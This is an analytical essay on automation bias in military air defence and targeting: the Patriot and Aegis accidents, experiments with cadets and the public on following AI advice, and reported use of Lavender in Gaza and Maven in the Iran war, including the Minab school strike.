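As in breast screening, the rarity of real cases made each alarm less reliable. Designers had intended the automatic protocol for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly everything on the screen would be hostile. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so a "hostile" label was much less likely to be correct. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and new displays, software and training.

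Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the accidents. The automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of ambiguous traffic, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews needed the mode against ballistic missiles and the Army gained confidence in it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that later investigated the accidents told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

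He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to watch a screen for 24 hours and then intervene correctly in the one minute that matters.

Distrusting the system also carries risks. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, and the rule did no harm only because Iraq launched no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software had prevented it from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Since 2003, the Army has taught crews how to question a classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar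 mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats around the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The crew mistook an Iran Air passenger plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the plane appeared on the radar.

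Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) draws on the Navy's official investigation, the Fogarty report, which found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including that the plane was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending as it approached the ship. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. If it did, and the crew overruled it, the accident is a clear case of under-reliance. But altitude readings do not identify an aircraft, so misreading them is not the same as rejecting a recommendation. Aegis also let the crew assign an identity to a track themselves, using its position, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions.

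Ding collects several explanations for the misreading. The display gave the altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s but failed to persuade his boss. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the falling distance to the plane for a falling altitude.

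A third explanation is that track numbers were confused. The airliner was at first track 4474. Aegis may then have merged it with another ship's track, numbered 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have seen an aircraft descending. If this is what happened, the crew believed the altitude Aegis displayed, but it belonged to the wrong plane, so trusting the system more would not have helped them.

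The official investigations put more weight on the crew's expectation of an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year before. On this account, the crew interpreted the evidence to fit what they expected. Later researchers have instead emphasized information overload and awkward displays. A fellow officer said that the tactical officer directing the ship's weapons used his computer screen for sticky notes, which is some evidence that he neglected the computer but is far from showing that he weighed the system's advice and rejected it.

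Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army, which encouraged trust in Patriot, with the Navy, which taught sailors to rely on their own judgment. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct response came. Sailors who distrusted their equipment could therefore still fire for the same reason as the Patriot crew.

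### Rules that only the builders could read

Patriot and Aegis were conventional programs that used classification rules written by engineers. The British inquiry could therefore examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad, and say that they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. If a neural network had classified the Tornado, there might have been no such rule to examine.

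It made much less difference to the crew, who had only a symbol on the screen and a minute to decide. The rule resembled a readable checklist, since it combined a flight profile with a missing IFF response. If the screen had listed those two criteria, someone might have remembered that a friendly aircraft descending to land with a broken transponder would meet both. Ding argues that such gaps arise because contractors finish a system before its users can influence it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis specification in one meeting of a few hours. The Fogarty report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

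### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people rely too much or too little on advice, since nobody investigates correct decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both errors in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese participants all lived in cities.

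Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and some of the features were partly or entirely hidden. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer.

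The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The experimenters told participants that the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training for the task or was still undergoing it. They also chose at random whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not revise their answers. The adviser said only whether the aircraft was friendly or an enemy, without giving reasons.

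Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Among well-tested advisers, they switched most often on the human analyst's advice, but among advisers still in testing, they switched more often on the AI's. People who had misidentified all five practice aircraft switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for people who had identified all five correctly.

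### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn's main result concerns participants' prior knowledge of AI. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

They combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and two quiz questions into an index *k* from 0 to 1. They then estimated the probability *p* that a participant would switch after the AI's advice:

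$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289k - 1.547k^2$$

Here *c* stands for everything else in the model, such as age and practice score. The squared term lets the curve rise and then fall. Horowitz and Kahn report that the probability of switching is 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaks at 25%, and falls to 16% for those with the most.

The formula peaks where *k* is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising side. The fall after the peak is much less certain. Nobody scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% it gives when *k* is 1 is an extrapolation. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The data therefore support a modest rise in switching among people who know a little about AI, and some decline after that, but they provide little evidence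 about real experts.

Switching is also not always over-reliance. The advice was right about half the time, so many switches were improvements. Participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly on average, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice that is right half the time. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among them, the share of relevant switches that led to a right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

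### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

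The main comparison uses only the AI's advice from the five easier rounds, when participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Predicted share following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

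The first and last percentages in each column differ mainly because they have different denominators. The cadets' 3.9% is a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. About half the trials had wrong advice, so the cadets made 20 mistakes in roughly 258 chances, or about 8%. The public made 143 in about 796, or 18%. The last percentages, 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, are predictions for the wrong-advice trials from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between the groups. They give a better idea of the risk when an AI is wrong. On either measure, the cadets made these errors less than half as often as the public.

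### A problem with the figures for rejected advice

The counts suggest that the measure of rejecting right advice includes people who had nothing to reject. The almost identical rates on this measure may therefore not support what Kahn and colleagues roughly conclude, that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did nothing to make them accept good advice.

The paper describes the 516 trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but in about half of them the cadet and the AI apparently agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice in total, so 516 is nearly all of them. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half.

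If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed is counted as rejecting right advice. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would score about 50%, barely above the 44% and 45% in the table. The measure would then penalise skill, and the cadets may have accepted useful corrections more readily than the public did. The paper's claim that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice has the same weakness. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

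### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education made them better at judging when to rely on the system, though they say they cannot prove it. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who can recognise an enemy aircraft by its wing tips has little reason to accept advice that it is friendly.

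The statistical model addressed this by adjusting for practice score, as well as for age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. The gap remained, and practice score had no significant effect. This is evidence against skill as the whole explanation, but five aircraft are a crude test, because someone who guessed could easily get three or four right. The practice rounds also had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft, so they may not have measured how well a person could do the task in seven seconds.

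The adjustment also weakens the AI-education explanation. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, averaging 0.41 against 0.25, but this had no significant effect in the model either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along the curve from the first experiment, towards well-judged reliance. The raw averages from that experiment are consistent with this, as switching peaked at around 0.22. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, and would predict that they switched slightly more than the public. The comparison is only approximate because the cadets' version of the index gave more weight to the quiz questions. Still, general knowledge of AI does not readily explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

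The two groups also took the test three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT came out between them. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is convincing for the task itself. The second is an assumption, and how people react to being told that an answer comes from an AI may have changed. Young people who have since caught a chatbot in a mistake may be more careful, at West Point or anywhere else.

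No adjustment removes the other differences between the two samples. The cadets attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets who volunteered for a survey about military decisions may also have tried harder than members of an online panel. A fairer study would test cadets before and after a course on AI, or compare them with students at a selective civilian university in the same month. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes well beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

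### Responding to a claim about testing

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy.

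The experimenters had made the "extensively tested" adviser wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets' extra confidence in it was misplaced. It was still reasonable, because the advisers gave no reasons for their verdicts and the cadets had only the aircraft itself and a sentence about testing to go on. The Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable. A manufacturer's statement about testing could mislead a real crew in the same way, particularly if the tests had taken place under different conditions.

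The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice far less than the public did, even though they scored slightly higher on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59). They were also more excited about AI and more worried that it was dangerous.

### How far the experiments apply to a real crew

The adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time, so the results may not carry over to a more accurate one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The cadets' low error rate might therefore rise with a more accurate AI. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

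More importantly, the comparison between the cadets and the public covers only rounds in which they could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, because nobody could be sure of the answer and following wrong advice was not necessarily a mistake in judgment. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not be sure either. They had no picture of the aircraft, no data link to headquarters and no reply from the transponder, and their only way to get more evidence was to wait and watch the radar.

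## Experiments on approving a strike

In offensive targeting, an army chooses what to attack, whereas an air-defence crew reacts to an aircraft that is already approaching. A decision-support system might search large amounts of intelligence data and propose a building as a target, which an officer then approves or rejects. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that automation bias will lead the officer to approve the system's proposals without properly checking them.

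The results of two sets of experiments seem to conflict on how willing people are to rely on AI when deciding whether to strike. Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. In a simulated drone task in the United States, people usually changed their answer when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random.

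### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system, of a type that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Participants assessed proposed strikes, with intelligence from either the system or human analysts. When planning the research, the team wrote in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human assessments because AI has limitations and it is unclear who is accountable for its mistakes.

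Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when they expected high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

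According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three items of source data to each strike scenario. The commenter also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An approval therefore reflects more than trust in the source of the intelligence.

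Neither the study's abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, and it may not have been large. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources and making one decision each, a gap of about six percentage points could be statistically significant. With samples of that size, the researchers could also have missed a gap of a few points in the second experiment. If the source data appeared only in the second experiment, some other difference between the two experiments might have helped to close the gap.

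### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Each participant flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each destination, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

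Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process images at all. It disagreed on half the trials, whether or not the participant was right, and participants never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike.

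| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The third row is γ, Guo and colleagues' level of reliance. In the trials with disagreement, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in the laboratory and 24 online. Over all the laboratory trials, it fell from 72% to about 63%.

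These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the students could tell good advice from bad. If 72.1% of their first answers were also right in the trials where the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were mistaken, but still followed more than half of the robot's wrong advice. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% and 62%, which would mean that people changed their answers more often when they had been right. In the researchers' statistical model, however, being right made people less likely to change their answer, so the online accuracy figures may be unreliable.

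Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and thought participants might have concluded that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty. But that was a weak clue, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree with a student who was right 72% of the time on about four of the 12 trials, and this one disagreed on six. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If someone is 65% sure of an answer and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, a conflicting answer from the robot has a 68% chance of being right, so switching is the better choice. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was competent, and nothing in the task let them test that belief.

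The robot's random agreement also affected participants' confidence, which rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when they kept their answer, although they had learned nothing about the target.

The robot's physical presence and humanlike appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a life-sized machine and a projected image of it. Online, people changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1% with a plain device that gave its verdicts in a text box. But the experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have followed a person's random advice just as often.

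### Lower approval with just as many mistakes

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Israeli study compared how willing people were to act on intelligence from a system and from a person. The drone experiments compared people's answers before and after the AI's advice, and checked both against the correct answers. For example, someone who approved 90% of strikes proposed by a person and 80% of those proposed by a system would rely less on the system, but would still approve most of the strikes it proposed.

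Average approval does not show whether people catch wrong recommendations. Suppose that officers review 100 proposed strikes. In 80 of them the target is what the intelligence indicates, and in 20 it is a civilian home that somebody has misidentified. The officers approve 80 of the 100 when they think human analysts proposed them, and 70 when they think a system did. The drop of ten could come about in two very different ways:

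| | Correct targets approved (of 80) | Wrong targets approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from human analysts | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Intelligence from the system, if officers catch more errors | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Intelligence from the system, if officers reject more correct targets | 56 | 14 | 70 |

If officers catch more errors, their extra caution about the system prevents ten attacks on homes. If they instead reject more correct targets, that caution prevents none, and their over-reliance is still 14/20, or 70%, about as high as in the drone experiments. A study that records only the totals cannot distinguish the two cases. Officers may therefore still miss many of the system's mistakes even when a study finds less approval for it.

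The word "aversion" is also doubtful here, because it implies people had evidence that the algorithm was the better guide. Soldiers who have no such evidence and trust a system less than they trust an intelligence officer may just be careful.

### Whether extra approvals are an improvement

The study's abstract presents the added information as beneficial because it reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. Participants may well have thought harder, but the published findings compare approval rates without reporting whether the additional approvals were correct, so the rise in approvals does not show that participants made better decisions.

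Suppose that, in the example, an explanation raises approval of the system's proposals from 70 to 80 and leaves the officers with the same results as they had with human analysts. The officers now approve ten more correct targets if they had been rejecting those, or attacks on ten more homes if they had been catching errors. The gap in approval between the two sources disappears in both cases. It could also disappear because officers who see the source data become warier of the human analysts' proposals.

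In earlier experiments, explanations led the medical students in Wuhan to accept more of GPT-4o's advice, right or wrong, while highlighted routes through large mazes helped people notice the AI's mistakes. Source data about a target could have either effect, depending on whether it reveals the mistake. Suppose a system identifies a man as a fighter because of his phone number, his contacts and a building he visits. If one report places him in another city at the time of a visit, an officer can notice the conflict. If he bought the phone second-hand from a fighter, all three items may be accurate and none will reveal the mistake.

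Another commenter on Schneier on Security, Clive Robinson, raised the related objection that an officer who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has left others out. Three items that support a strike offer little protection if the system chose them for that reason. The items also show the evidence about the target but not how the system weighed it, so the model can remain as opaque as before.

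Part of the decision to approve a strike has no agreed correct answer. The law of war prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and reasonable officers can disagree about where that limit lies. But researchers can decide in advance whether a fictitious target is a fighter or a shopkeeper. They could then mix wrong identifications with correct ones, randomly vary whether officers are told that a system or a person made them and whether officers see the underlying data, and count how many errors each group approves.

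### Other reasons for the different results

The participants in the drone experiments were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Military personnel may be harder to sway, as the West Point cadets were, although the cadets could check the advice against a picture.

Drone participants could not check anything when the robot spoke, because the eight photographs had passed in about five seconds and the symbols were gone. The Israeli participants had a case on the screen to assess, and in the second experiment they also had some of the evidence behind it. Drone participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so the time pressure affected what they saw rather than how long they could think. Those who gave in to the robot had been less confident in their initial answer, averaging about 50 out of 100, than those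 who kept theirs, who averaged about 66.

The drone participants also committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, so researchers could see each change of mind, whereas approvals in the Israeli study included strikes that the participant would have approved without the system's recommendation. Committing first may have made the drone participants more reluctant to switch, so it probably doesn't explain why they switched so often.

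The harm a mistake could do may explain more. In both drone experiments, people were less likely to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might resist unreliable AI advice more when following it means doing harm than when it means refraining. This fits the Israeli finding that people were most reluctant to act on the system's intelligence when many civilians were at risk. The robot often recommended withdrawing when it disagreed with participants, whereas relying on the Israeli system meant approving an attack.

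Some people also separate an AI's information from its moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a person. One said the robot was "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None of the participants advised by the robot reported following it blindly. Self-reports are weak evidence about behaviour, but these suggest why an officer might accept a system's identification of a target and still hesitate to accept the civilian deaths a strike would cause.

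### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

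The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly, but the object the stranger was carrying made a large difference. In the sharper version of the first set of clips, the estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. They therefore shot many people who were holding cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes.

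Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. That would explain why the results differed from those of the drone experiments, where participants had nothing to look at when they received the advice. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The study is too small to show that labels have no effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.21 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.41. For a decision that trainees got right 70% of the time, that interval corresponds to a range of 61% to 78%. The estimates for the other clips were less precise. The result is a reason not to assume that people will always follow a label on a screen, but it cannot rule out an effect that would matter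 in combat.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested 113 people in a simulated crisis between the United States and North Korea. Participants went through five scenarios, each with 25 early-warning indicators and a time limit of 1 minute 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data.

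In the last scenario the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier scenario.

The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44. If two or three of the 11 had not launched, the difference from the group without an AI would no longer have been statistically significant. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only one scenario tested their response to a false warning. No group had a human adviser, so, as Tao acknowledges, a credible warning from a person might have had the same effect. The results justify a larger experiment but are weak evidence of how often a real commander would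 launch.

Unlike the Israeli participants, these people faced a warning that the other evidence contradicted, so the launches measure how often they followed bad advice. Tao recommends letting operators experience failures in training, because a single failure seems to have removed the AI's influence. But the last scenario contained only a false warning, and people who had seen the AI fail might have ignored a true one as well.

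## Targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders mostly rely on anonymous soldiers and officials to learn how an army uses a targeting system in war, and the army often disputes their accounts. This is true of the two best-known systems. The Israeli military used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and the United States used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

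### What officers said about Lavender

Lavender gives people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the method as positive-unlabeled learning. This method trains a system on data about known members and many people of unknown status, and the system learns to score people by how closely they resemble the known members. Someone then chooses a cut-off, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

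A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, lists factors that could raise a person's Lavender score, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing address or phone number. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people whose homes have been destroyed also move often and borrow phones. If Lavender learned before the war to associate these changes with militants, it could have given displaced people higher scores once the bombing started.

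*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 magazine, gave the first detailed account, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes one officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the 20 seconds served mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army did not require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

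According to the same officers, the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. Fortune (2024), which summarised the investigation, could not verify their claims. The 90% figure comes from an internal assessment that no outsider has audited. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, which may be very different from the number attacked.

### The military's denial and the later account

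The Israeli military replied that Lavender was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In June 2024 the military described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that such tools are used only at a very preliminary stage, before legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations.

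These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military's statements are mostly about what the system is and what the army's rules require, while the officers described how much checking took place. A database can rank people by suspicion, and analysts may not investigate each person even if the rules require it.

The Post's sources described how the army changed its rules for confirming predictions from Lavender. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources. When the war began, the army reduced this to one, according to two people familiar with the work. At times analysts only had to confirm that the target was male, and one soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work". The investigation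 does not give the threshold score, so the evidence of how much certainty commanders demanded comes from these rule changes. The military told the Post that its tools had made its work more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

The Post also found that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person, although an analyst could open the underlying information with a double click. The Israeli personnel in the replica experiment were warier of the algorithm's recommendations, but a commander can't apply that extra caution without knowing the source.

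### Maven and the language model inside it

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, such as surveillance and logistics, on a commander's screen. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also helped to assess strikes afterwards.

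The American version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, but sources differ on what Claude did. According to War on the Rocks, Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts would be accurate if Claude picked out a building and an officer then nominated it as a target. Neither source reports how often officers rejected suggestions, so neither can be used to measure over-reliance.

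The pace of the campaign is better documented. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces had hit 5,500 by 11 March, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American operation, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

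### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, says they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In late November, O'Connor gave the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

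By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from satellite images and anonymous officials. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

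Maven's role in the strike is not established. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with an outdated classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If so, Maven passed on an error that was already in its data, but the military might have attacked the site without Maven. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

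The best-supported cause is outdated data. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show a wall separating it from the base since about 2015, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. With the old classification in that database, a recommendation could have been wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound. An explanation that accurately gave "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the reason would have made the target look more convincing. Knowing the date of the evidence would have helped a reviewer more than knowing how the model weighed it.

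The speed of the planning may explain why nobody corrected the record. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise the targets, and Maven did in minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised questions about the school.

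The evidence of over-reliance is that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though officials did not know why they expected this. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the information was current, they made an error of omission. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", which would be under-reliance. Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people, but they call for different remedies. Adding warnings would help staff who wrongly assumed the software was checking the data, but not officials who were already ignoring warnings.

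After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

### How much time each recommendation gets

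War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. This is really the average interval between strikes. It would be the review time only if one person approved every strike that day, without a break, and nobody had examined the targets beforehand. In practice, many people share the work, and some of it takes place weeks in advance. The average time available is

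$$\text{time per recommendation} = \frac{\text{number of reviewers} \times \text{time each can spend}}{\text{number of recommendations}}$$

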